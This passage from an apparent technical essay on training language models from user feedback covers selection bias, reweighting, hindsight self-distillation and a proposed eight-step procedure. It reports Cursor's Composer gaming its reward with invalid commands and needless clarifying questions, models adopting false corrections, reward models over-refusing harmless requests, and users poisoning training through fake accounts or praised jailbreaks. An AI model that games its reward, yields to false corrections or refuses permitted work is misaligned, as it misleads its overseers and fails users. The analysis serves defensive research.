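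When few people rate, hostile raters also have a large effect. In the example with 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, ten more thumbs-down from one troll would cut the score from 44% to 35%. A developer can limit how much each account counts. Ignoring raters who often disagree with everyone else is riskier, because someone who is alone in noticing an error also disagrees with everyone else. In private conversations, there is usually no other rating of the same answer to compare with.

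### Differences between tasks and languages

People who react also use the model for different things than people who don't. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. In the data from Claude, relationships and lifestyle had the highest share of conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, at about 8%. The share was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The two products have different users, but a developer who trained on hearts could easily collect many examples from the kinds of conversation where a model's influence is most worrying.

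Ratings also differ between tasks. National Review quotes the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues as finding that users and an automated classifier both rated messages asking for information or advice higher than other messages. This may be because ChatGPT is better at answering questions than at producing finished work, or because users can't see career advice fail the way they can a spreadsheet formula.

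Feedback also depends on whether people finish a task. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) analysed 5,000 rated conversations with assistants that guide people through practical tasks. Users who completed the task gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.17 out of 5. An assistant that asked for a rating only at the last step would miss everyone who had given up.

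Annotators can't reliably reconstruct the ratings that silent users would have given. In the same study, three annotators rated 100 conversations from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated well with one another (0.70) but only weakly with the users' own (0.24). The users may have known things that weren't in the transcript, or they may have rated erratically.

For less common languages, there may be hardly any ratings to reweight. Suppose 900 of 1,000 conversations are in English and 100 are in Welsh, and the model answers well in 85% of the English ones but only half of the Welsh ones. If users rate 3% of the English conversations and 1% of the Welsh ones, the developer gets 27 English ratings and one Welsh rating. Giving the Welsh rating more weight would make one person's opinion represent all 100 Welsh conversations. People in different countries may also differ in how readily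 they complain, so a lower score in one language doesn't prove the answers are worse.

### Songs that people chose to rate

Researchers studied this problem in film and music recommendations long before chatbots. Statisticians call data *missing at random* if the chance that a value is missing depends only on information they have. If that chance also depends on the missing value, the data are *missing not at random*. Ratings are missing not at random when people's opinions of a film or song affect whether they rate it.

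Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, studied which songs users of Yahoo's music service LaunchCast chose to rate. They asked users to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, then compared these ratings with the ones the same people had given by choice. The voluntary ratings included many times more four- and five-star scores. When asked, 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

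The researchers could estimate how often users rated a song, depending on how much they liked it, by using the random ratings as a reference.

| User's opinion of the song | Chance that the service had their rating |
|---|---|
| One star | 1.4% |
| Two stars | 1.1% |
| Three stars | 2.7% |
| Four stars | 6.3% |
| Five stars | 22.5% |

These figures depend on both which songs people chose to rate and which songs LaunchCast played them. Most people said they "very often" rated songs they hated, but they seldom heard such songs because LaunchCast tried to play music they liked. Chatbot users see the answers they ask for even when they dislike them, so the table can't be used to predict their behaviour. In many chatbots, complaints are more common than praise.

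Allowing for the different response rates, as measured from 400 people's ratings of random songs, cut the error in predicting ratings of such songs by over 40%. When Marlin and colleagues instead had the model learn the rates mostly from volunteered ratings, the error still fell, but by much less. The model's main failure was treating nearly all the missing ratings as two-star ones.

### Weighting each rating by its chance of arriving

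If a developer knows how likely each conversation was to get a rating, the correction is simple. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, borrowed a method from medical statistics called inverse-propensity scoring. The propensity pᵢ is the probability that conversation i gets a rating. For N conversations, the estimate of average quality is

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ / pᵢ,

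where the sum covers only the rated conversations, and yᵢ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Conversation i contributes yᵢ/pᵢ with probability pᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it contributes yᵢ, exactly as it would if everyone rated.

If 2% of satisfied users leave a rating, each of the 16 thumbs-up represents 50 satisfied users. Together they represent 800 of the 1,000 conversations, which gives the correct estimate of 80% satisfied.

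The method fails if any kind of conversation has no chance of getting a rating. If everyone who receives a dangerous answer closes the window without rating it, there are no ratings to give extra weight. A very small chance also causes trouble, because at a response rate of 0.1%, one stray click counts for a thousand conversations.

The propensities also have to be right. A developer who believed that 4% of satisfied users rate, when only 2% do, would give each thumbs-up half the proper weight and estimate quality at 40%. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, lists the evaluation of propensities for self-selected ratings as an open problem. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) extends the same weighting to cases where several factors affect who rates, so the developer has more to estimate.

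Schnabel and colleagues describe two ways to estimate propensities. One predicts whether people rate from recorded facts such as their age or the type of product. It works only if those facts account for the whole effect of satisfaction on whether people rate, which seems unlikely for a chatbot. The other compares volunteered ratings with a small random sample. Using about 5% of Yahoo's random ratings as that sample, Schnabel and colleagues cut the mean squared error of their predicted song ratings from 1.89 to 0.99.

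They also found that rough propensities were better than ignoring selection in all their tests, but those tests didn't include a product that changes how people respond. If the developer keeps using the old weights after releasing the friendlier sign-off, the 32 thumbs-up count as 1,600 good answers in 1,000 conversations, which is obviously wrong. A common version of the method, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, gives a believable 89%, and the developer would conclude that the new model was better.

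### Two counts and three unknowns

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to correct chatbot ratings without knowing the propensities. Their method sorts conversations by topic and allows each topic to have its own quality, q, and its own response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users. For n conversations on a topic, the expected counts are

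thumbs-up = n × q × r₊

thumbs-down = n × (1 − q) × r₋.

The developer observes two counts but has three unknowns, so many combinations of values for the unknowns fit the counts equally well, as in the earlier example with 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down in 1,000 conversations.

| Good answers | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 4% |
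| 80% | 2% | 10% |
| 95% | 1.7% | 40% |

Every row produces the same ratings, so the developer can't tell which row is correct by using a better statistical model or collecting more data of the same kind. The developer needs outside knowledge of how often people respond.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested their method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers to each prompt and scores from GPT-4. They counted answers that scored at least 7 out of 10 as good, which was 62.5% of them. They then simulated which answers users would rate. In the simulation, satisfied users responded 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond.

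| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% |
| Raw average of the ratings | 26.2% |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% |
| Separate response rates for each topic, with weak assumptions | 30.0% |
| One pair of response rates for all topics | 84.7% |
| Separate response rates for each topic, with outside knowledge | 54.8% |

Weighting by topic helped somewhat by correcting for topics that attracted more ratings, but dissatisfied users within each topic were still more likely to rate.

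The estimate used outside knowledge that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with wide margins of error for both figures. Its 95% range was 37.6% to 72.0%. The ranges from 50 repeated simulations all contained the true value, but a developer can't determine from a range this wide whether most answers are good.

The test also favored the method, because the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from 2% to 12%, which average exactly the 7% that the method assumed. A developer who knows that average hardly needs the rest of the model. About 4.4% of the simulated conversations got a thumbs-up, and dividing that by 7% gives a satisfaction rate of 62%, which is almost exactly right. If the developer had assumed 5%, the same division would have given 87%. In a version of the simulation with no link between satisfaction and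 responding, the raw average was off by only 2.5 points, while the informed method was off by 12.5.

Finding the right response rates for a real product is harder. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the thumbs counts by first assuming that half the answers are good. For 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down in 1,000 conversations, that gives 3.2% and 4%, which is the 50% row of the earlier table. The shortcut therefore pulls the estimate towards 50%, even if the true figure is 80%. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the wide margins allow for such errors, but the margins only make the estimate less certain and don't bring it closer to the true figure.

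They also say that the assumed rates carry over to new models as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. There is good reason to doubt this, because training Meta's chatbot changed how often people gave hearts even though the button stayed the same.

All the responses in this study were simulated, and the method assumes that people rate honestly. The analysis left out about half of the conversations because they didn't fit any topic. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, also cite a real product whose ratings implied 34% quality when the "recovered" figure was 83%. Those numbers come from an earlier description of the method, Gupta and Morandi's (2025) *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. They show how large a correction the method can make, but not that the correction was right.

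### Corrections that anyone can send

It doesn't matter which users choose to give feedback when the developer can check what they report. If someone writes that the working-days function counts the last day twice, the developer can test it on two dates. A confirmed fault is real even if the reporter is a heavy user, a troll or the only one in a million to write in. A false report fails the same test, so it takes some of the developer's time but doesn't corrupt the data.

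One report like this is enough to justify a fix, but the number of reports doesn't show how common the fault is. If payroll clerks report errors and students don't, the developer will fix the payroll errors and may never hear about the errors students encounter. To decide which faults to fix first, the developer needs to know how often they occur among people who don't report them.

### Asking a random sample

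The most reliable way to learn about silent users is to choose conversations at random and ask the people in them for feedback. The developer then controls each person's chance of being asked. For example, the developer could request feedback on 1% of English conversations and 20% of Welsh ones, then give each English reply twenty times the weight of a Welsh one. The sample should include people who have stopped using the product. A pop-up at the next visit would miss them, but an email can reach some of them if the developer has permission to send it.

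People give feedback far more often when asked than on their own. In Nam and colleagues' study, developers used the thumbs buttons in about 2% of conversations. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a small trial in which 11 people submitted feedback on their completed analyses. They submitted 96 responses for 111 conversations, or 86.5%, with individual rates from 67% to 100%. The true response rate could be higher, because some analyses took several conversations and others may have been outside the study. But a few specialists in a trial are much easier to persuade to give feedback than the general public is.

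Even when a developer asks users at random for feedback, the users still choose whether to reply. Marlin and colleagues gave random songs only to people who had clicked a link to join their study. Suppose a developer asks about 1,000 conversations, 800 of them good, and gets replies from half of the satisfied users and 70% of the dissatisfied ones. Of the 540 replies, 74% would be positive, which is below the true 80% but much closer to it than the original 44%.

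A high response rate also limits how wrong the result can be. If all 460 people who didn't reply were dissatisfied, the true satisfaction rate would be 40%, and if they were all satisfied, it would be 86%. With only 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down from 1,000 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 98%.

The developer can narrow the range by following up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Suppose they pick 100 of the 460, offer each a small payment, and hear from 80, of whom 70 are satisfied. Depending on what the remaining 20 think, between 70% and 90% of the original non-responders are satisfied, which puts the overall figure between 72% and 81%, plus or minus sampling error. For coding requests, the developer can also test the code the model gave to people who still don't reply. The developer needs to repeat the follow-up when a new model is released,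 since a change in tone may change who responds.

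## How to train on user reactions without amplifying errors

Every method of training on user reactions assumes something about what a reaction means. In the earlier example of a function that excludes US federal holidays, the user wrongly says that the model forgot Good Friday. Training on this complaint would make the model worse whether the method treats the original answer as bad, treats a revised answer that includes Good Friday as better, or trains the model to answer as if it had read the complaint in advance.

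| Method | What it takes a reaction to mean | A case where that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating praised answers | The answer was good | A customer gives thanks for a booking that failed |
| Hindsight self-distillation | The model should have answered as if it had already read the message | The user's correction is false |
| Reward model built from reactions | Similar answers deserve the same grade | A user complains about a correct refusal |
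| Preference pairs from revisions | The revision is better than the original | The reviser misread the complaint |
| Rewarding longer conversations | People who stay are satisfied | People stay to argue |
| Learning from what users keep | Whatever they left in place is right | Nobody looked at it |

### Hindsight self-distillation

A model often writes a better answer once it has seen the user's complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses this ability to make the model its own teacher. Let x be the conversation up to the request, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. For each token yᵢ of the answer, the method computes a number called the advantage:

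Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the token. The training then works as follows.

1. The model answers a request, and the system records the probability of each token.
2. The user writes another message.
3. The system gives the model the original request again, adds the user's message, and tells the model to use this "future user message" as a guide.
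4. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only computes how probable each token of the old answer would now be.
5. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

In the earlier example, the model replied "YES, water is wet", and the user objected to the extra words. Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers that of the first extra token from 0.6 to 0.03. The advantages are +0.12 and −3.0, so training barely affects "YES" and strongly discourages what follows. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would have discouraged both.

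The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues selected for signs of feedback. They also trained one of the four, Qwen3-8B, on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores.

| Test | Before | Trained on WildFeedback | Trained on random conversations |
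|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, LLM judge) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so chance could account for a point or two, but all four models improved on both AlpacaEval and IFEval. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on hard prompts. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the method was doing something other than copying old conversations.

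The paper also gives a theoretical argument for the method. Under assumptions it calls idealised, the advantage of a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a correction term. One assumption is that the model treats the follow-up as a Bayesian would, as evidence about which answer came before it. Taken literally, this would favour the answers users complain about. People write "I said YES or NO only" after long answers, so a Bayesian who saw that message would think a long answer more likely. The method works in practice because the prompt tells the model to treat the message as guidance, an instruction the derivation doesn't account for.

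### What the advantage measures

The advantage measures how much a word's log probability would change if the model took the user's message as guidance, whether or not the user was right. Suppose a model correctly says that Good Friday is not a federal holiday, and the user insists that it is. If the model is easily swayed, the probability of its "not" might fall from 0.95 to 0.30, an advantage of −1.15. In a less easily swayed model, it might fall only to 0.90, an advantage of −0.05. The training signal from the false correction is then about twenty times as strong for the first model as for the second.

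Current models differ widely in how readily they adopt a user's suggestion. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a user's suggestion to factual questions. Half of the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model could answer, and half were right answers to questions it had missed. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from an apparently reliable source, such as a textbook, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. A developer who uses a model that rarely adopts suggestions as the teacher will therefore pass on fewer false corrections, but also fewer true ones.

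The same study found that models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only a fact-checker would see the answer. They seem to use the claim as information, rather than only agreeing with whoever will read the answer. Hindsight training is therefore vulnerable to false corrections, even though the user never sees what the teacher computes.

Letting the teacher reason before it scores the old answer might help. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), whether a model corrects itself or gives in under pushback depends on how much it may write before answering. In hindsight self-distillation, the teacher scores the old answer immediately, without first considering whether the user is right. A developer could add that step, though it would take more computation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* suggests that the hindsight prompt could also contain principles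 for interpreting feedback.

The method can't learn from users who leave after one answer. The researchers dropped about 6,000 of WildFeedback's 20,000 conversations because they had no follow-up, and most conversations in WildChat as a whole end that way. When a user moves to an unrelated subject, the advantages are close to zero but occasionally slightly positive, so a user who gives up on a bad answer and asks about something else may weakly reinforce that answer.

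Repeating the process can also make a model less safe. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models in rounds, with each round's model teaching the next. The models became much more willing to help with harmful requests, even though the simulated users had praised their refusals. The same thing happened when the feedback was a fixed, harmless phrase unrelated to the request. The training requests were harmful, and randomly chosen harmless ones did not have this effect in early trials, so ordinary logs may be safer. But a developer can't assume that training on praise for a behaviour will preserve it. A developer can measure how much of any change depends on what users wrote by doing a control run with follow-ups taken from other conversations.

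### Grades from follow-up messages

In WildReward, Peng and colleagues turned follow-ups into grades for a reward model. A language model sorted the messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and chose the neutral level unless it had strong evidence for another. The researchers then threw the neutral messages away, which left about 186,000 exchanges with grades from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probability that an answer's grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

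R = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3).

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. This is the average grade the model predicts, so anything that reliably pleases users, including flattery, will raise it.

Even so, the grades contained information about accuracy. One benchmark pairs correct answers with wrong ones that have a more attractive style. The larger version of WildReward chose the correct answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models, several of them much bigger. On a more general benchmark it scored 86.0%, below most of the conventional models.

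Complaints about correct refusals did harm out of proportion to their number. The researchers used a language model to find them and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. On harmful requests, the smaller version of WildReward then preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the corrections. But it also favoured refusals too often on harmless requests, where it preferred the helpful answer 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

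Peng and colleagues also counted a relevant follow-up question as mild approval because they took it as a sign that the user was engaged. Other researchers count similar messages as complaints, so a request such as "Could you provide more details?" could raise an answer's grade in one dataset and lower it in another.

### Pairs from revised answers

WildFeedback pairs the answer a user complained about with a better one that GPT-4 wrote from a summary of what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues trained three small models on such pairs, and one of them, Phi 3, improved from 24.3 to 34.9 on AlpacaEval. For comparison, they also trained on pairs in which GPT-4 wrote both answers to standard requests and judged which was better. Those pairs raised Phi 3's score to 32.5, so about three-quarters of the gain was available without any user reactions.

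The researchers made six such comparisons, using different models and ways of writing the answers. The pairs based on users did better in five, but their average advantage across all six was less than two points. The two kinds of pair also used different requests, which may explain some of that advantage.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, revise its answers given the user's follow-up, then trained it to prefer the revisions. An LLM judge compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones.

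| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| New answers written without the follow-up | 46.3% |
| Revisions written with the follow-up | 52.0% |

The follow-ups seem to have added about six points to what rewriting alone achieved. But the users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers replaced with ones that Llama wrote to fit the surrounding conversation, so no user had seen either answer in a pair.

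Filtering mattered much more than the follow-ups. The researchers discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Training on the unfiltered revisions improved the result by 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points for those that passed the filter. The filter therefore determines much of what the model learns from users. If it undervalued repairs that depend on what the user said, the weakness described earlier, it would remove some of the best examples.

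Both methods use the content of the complaint. Liu and colleagues instead used only whether a reaction was positive or negative, training two small models towards praised answers and away from criticised ones. The results were mixed. With reactions from LMSYS, one model's score on the harder benchmark fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

Some older work on chatbots ignored what users said in their replies. When Pang and colleagues chose messages by the predicted chance of any reply, controversial messages became more common. When they aimed for replies of at least 20 words, human judges preferred the new messages by 12 points, the largest gain in the study, but unfriendly messages rose from 9% to 12.5%. A developer choosing a target by human preference alone would have picked the 20-word target despite that rise.

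### Training on live use

A few companies have described training on reactions from products in daily use. Cursor's Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

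0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. Acceptance is good evidence for teaching it that, because programmers know what they were about to type, but it doesn't show that the code was correct.

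Cursor uses similar training for Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. The company can release a new version every five hours, after checking it on a set of tests. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two ways the model exploited its reward. One involved the commands Composer issues, such as one to read a file, which must follow an exact format. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

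Composer also learned to ask needless clarifying questions before risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The company noticed the model editing less and less often and changed the reward. Both cases show a risk in cleaning feedback data. If a developer drops a whole category of result, the model may learn to produce more of it.

Tencent's code-completion system learns from the programmer's own code rather than from a yes or no. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes how the system waits until the programmer has moved on to another part of the file, then trains the model to suggest the code that now fills the gap. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The paper calls the final code verified, but the programmer may not have run it. Acceptance is also a user reaction, so the study doesn't show how much more often the suggestions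 worked.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot product whose developers tried many signals, including emoji reactions and requests for a new answer. They kept only predictions of whether the user would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used these to select training examples. The paper calls the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question. The prediction about continuing deserves particular caution, given what happened when Pang and colleagues rewarded replies.

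### A procedure in eight steps

The following order puts the cheap decisions first and keeps the final test separate from everything users said.

| Step | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the user could know | Staff must write rules for each kind of request | Two reviewers sort the same reactions differently |
| 2. Drop or down-weight reactions to results users couldn't check | Loses complaints from the few who looked the result up | The model produces more answers that users can't check |
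| 3. Separate personal taste from general corrections | Needs a record of each user's preferences | Answers change in length or tone for people who never asked |
| 4. Abstain on unclear reactions | Loses weak but real signals | The share of unclear reactions grows after each release |
| 5. Correct for who responds | Makes the results noisier | A handful of reactions carry most of the weight |
| 6. Mix in true outcomes | Tests, access to records and expert time | The model improves only on what the tests cover |
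| 7. Cap the weight of approval | Slower learning of what people like | Approval rises while true outcomes stay flat or fall |
| 8. Hold out a test that ratings don't touch | Good tasks that can't go into training, and regular replacements | Test scores rise while confirmed failures in live use do not fall |

Suppose users leave 1,000 reactions to an assistant that writes code, answers questions and makes bookings. All the numbers in this example are invented.

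The developer first decides what users could know about each kind of request, before reading any reactions, so that a flattering comment can't influence the decision. The developer then divides the batch accordingly.

| What the user could know | Approvals | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| The result, for instance from running the code | 180 | 120 |
| Their own aim or taste | 130 | 120 |
| A fact they could have checked, but may not have | 190 | 60 |
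| Nothing about the result, as with a change in a hidden database | 170 | 30 |

**Step 2.** The developer stops treating the 200 reactions in the last row as evidence, which leaves 800. It keeps the exchanges themselves on file, because Composer's broken commands show what can happen when failures disappear from the data. It also keeps the 250 reactions to checkable facts as evidence for now, noting that the users may not have checked those facts.

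**Step 3.** Of the 250 reactions about aims and taste, 200 concern only the person who wrote them, so each goes into that user's settings. The other 50 are complaints that would apply to anyone with the same request, for example that the model should have asked which holidays the office observes. The general batch now has 600 reactions.

A general model shouldn't simply follow the majority. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 50% preferred full answers and 36% preferred concise ones. A model trained on everyone's remarks about length would suit the larger group but give more than a third of users longer answers than they prefer.

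Training a model on one user's reactions can work quickly. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a simulated user wanted short, casual answers, and after 50 exchanges an LLM judge preferred the adapted model's answers more than 85% of the time. The researchers had told the judge to consider style and ignore factual correctness, so a developer who adapts a model to one person should test separately whether its answers are still true.

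**Step 4.** Another 140 reactions are unclear, such as "hm, ok" or a request for more detail. Dropping them leaves 460, of which 270 are approvals and 190 are complaints. The developer should still check some of the dropped exchanges against true outcomes. If the answers that drew "hm, ok" are wrong unusually often, the phrase is a sign of a wrong answer.

**Step 5.** English speakers wrote 414 of the remaining 460 reactions, or 90%, but account for only 60% of conversations. The developer multiplies the weight of each of their reactions by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and the weight of each of the other 46 by 0.4/0.1, or 4. The total weight is still 460, and the balance between approvals and complaints stays about the same if the two groups reacted in similar ways.

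Weighting reduces precision, however. The usual formula for the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 460² / 920 = 230, so the weighted batch is only as precise as 230 equally weighted reactions. The weights also can't correct for satisfied and dissatisfied people responding at different rates. Correcting for that requires the random sampling described earlier.

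The number of users matters as well as the number of reactions. Peng and colleagues trained better reward models when ten times as many people contributed to a dataset of the same size. Jin and colleagues also got better results with data from 1,268 users than with a similar amount from ten. Limiting how many reactions count from each account is therefore worthwhile even when every user is honest.

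**Step 6.** The developer now replaces as many reactions as possible with true outcomes.

- Tests cover the 260 reactions from people who saw their results. They show that 7 of the 150 approved programs are broken and that 11 of the 110 complaints are mistaken.
- The booking database settles the 200 exchanges from step 2. Of the 170 that drew thanks, 102 were failures.
- A reviewer checks the 40 remaining complaints about facts and finds that 14 of the users were wrong.

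This gives 500 exchanges with a true outcome. The 40 general remarks about aims left after step 4 and 120 unchecked approvals of factual answers bring the total to 660. The failed bookings are now examples of what to avoid. A developer who treated the thanks as proof of success would have rewarded all 102. In Kongsilp's simulations, runs trained on even a few failed attempts on the first night usually collapsed.

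The developer can also use the 14 mistaken corrections by pairing each original answer with the version the user asked for and training the model to prefer the original. The training data should include the 26 correct ones too. Otherwise the model may learn to ignore all corrections, as the link between sycophancy and useful updating would suggest.

**Step 7.** The 120 unchecked approvals are the weakest evidence left, so the developer limits them to 10% of the total weight. The other 540 exchanges have a weight of 1 each, so the approvals can have a combined weight of 60, or 0.5 each.

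Meta's experiment with heart reactions gives some idea of what capping the weight on user reactions can do. Han and colleagues gave predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 in one version of their chatbot and 0.3 in another, keeping the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in both. The lower weight raised hearts by 9.7% with little loss of helpfulness, while the higher one raised them by 28% with a much larger loss.

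A reward's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. If approval scores vary five times as much as helpfulness scores, a weight of 0.1 on approval has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 would if both varied equally, not far below the 0.7 on helpfulness. The developer should put the scores on the same scale before setting the cap. The cap also does not limit approval that enters through the other rewards or the tests, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

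**Step 8.** Before training, the developer set aside 500 tasks with known answers from tests and experts. User ratings did not influence which tasks it chose. The old model completes 400 of them. The new model completes 415, including 25 that the old one failed, but fails 10 that the old one completed. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about six tasks, so a gap of 15 is fairly strong evidence of improvement.

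Suppose the developer also trains a model on the original 1,000 reactions, unchanged. It gets approval from 74% of users, compared with 70% for the carefully trained model, but completes only 375 of the held-out tasks. A developer who looked only at approval would release the worse model.

Predicted approval can't replace the held-out test. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using this score to block releases, but only alongside separate checks of safety, factual accuracy and instruction following, because it mainly reflects a positive tone. The held-out test should also include requests the model ought to refuse and harmless ones it ought to answer, because training easily changed how models handled both in the studies above.

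### Users who try to steer the model

People who want to change a model's behaviour can get it to give the answer they want and then praise that answer, as the jailbreakers in LMSYS did. Hindsight self-distillation gives them a more direct route, because it puts their message in the teacher's prompt and tells the teacher to use it as a guide. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* acknowledges that the method can't distinguish honest signals from hostile ones.

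Attacks are easiest on subjects that few people ask about. Suppose 30 honest users react to answers about a small company's product in a month. Someone who sent one reaction from each of 40 accounts would supply 57% of the feedback. A limit on reactions per account wouldn't help, and an average over all subjects would barely move. The developer could limit how far reactions change answers on any one subject in a single round, and require outside evidence for larger changes. Real faults in answers on rarely discussed subjects would then take longer to fix.

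Filters based on instructions give only partial protection. Shi and colleagues added the line "The response should be safe" when GPT-4 wrote preferred answers, but warn that this isn't foolproof. Han and colleagues tried to remove unsafe examples from the training data for their reward model, saw little improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward instead. Where true outcomes exist, testing against them is a better defence because it also exposes false reports.

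Keeping personal preferences out of the general model also limits the damage, because a user who trains their own version to be rude doesn't change anyone else's. But a user can still train the safeguards out of their own version, perhaps within a few dozen exchanges if safeguards change as quickly as style did, so refusal tests have to cover personal versions too.

### Consent

To learn from a thumbs-down, a developer needs the whole conversation, but the user may think they are sending only a click. The conversation might contain a payroll file or a letter about a dispute with a landlord, and the employees and the landlord never agreed to the use of their information. Liu and colleagues warn that training on people's conversations can leak private information. Developers should tell users what a click sends and ask separately for permission to train on it. They should remove other people's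 details even when the user has agreed.

Users also can't easily withdraw permission after training, because the model's weights mix together what it learned from everyone. A developer can wait a few weeks before training on new conversations and delete any that users withdraw in that time. This delay conflicts with releasing a new version every five hours, which leaves users almost no time to reconsider.

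Asking for permission will change the data. People with confidential work are more likely to refuse, so the developer will have fewer reactions from hospitals and law firms and should account for this in step 5. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback if they know that models will learn from it. Some will write clearer corrections, and others will write to influence training rather than to correct the answer in front of them.
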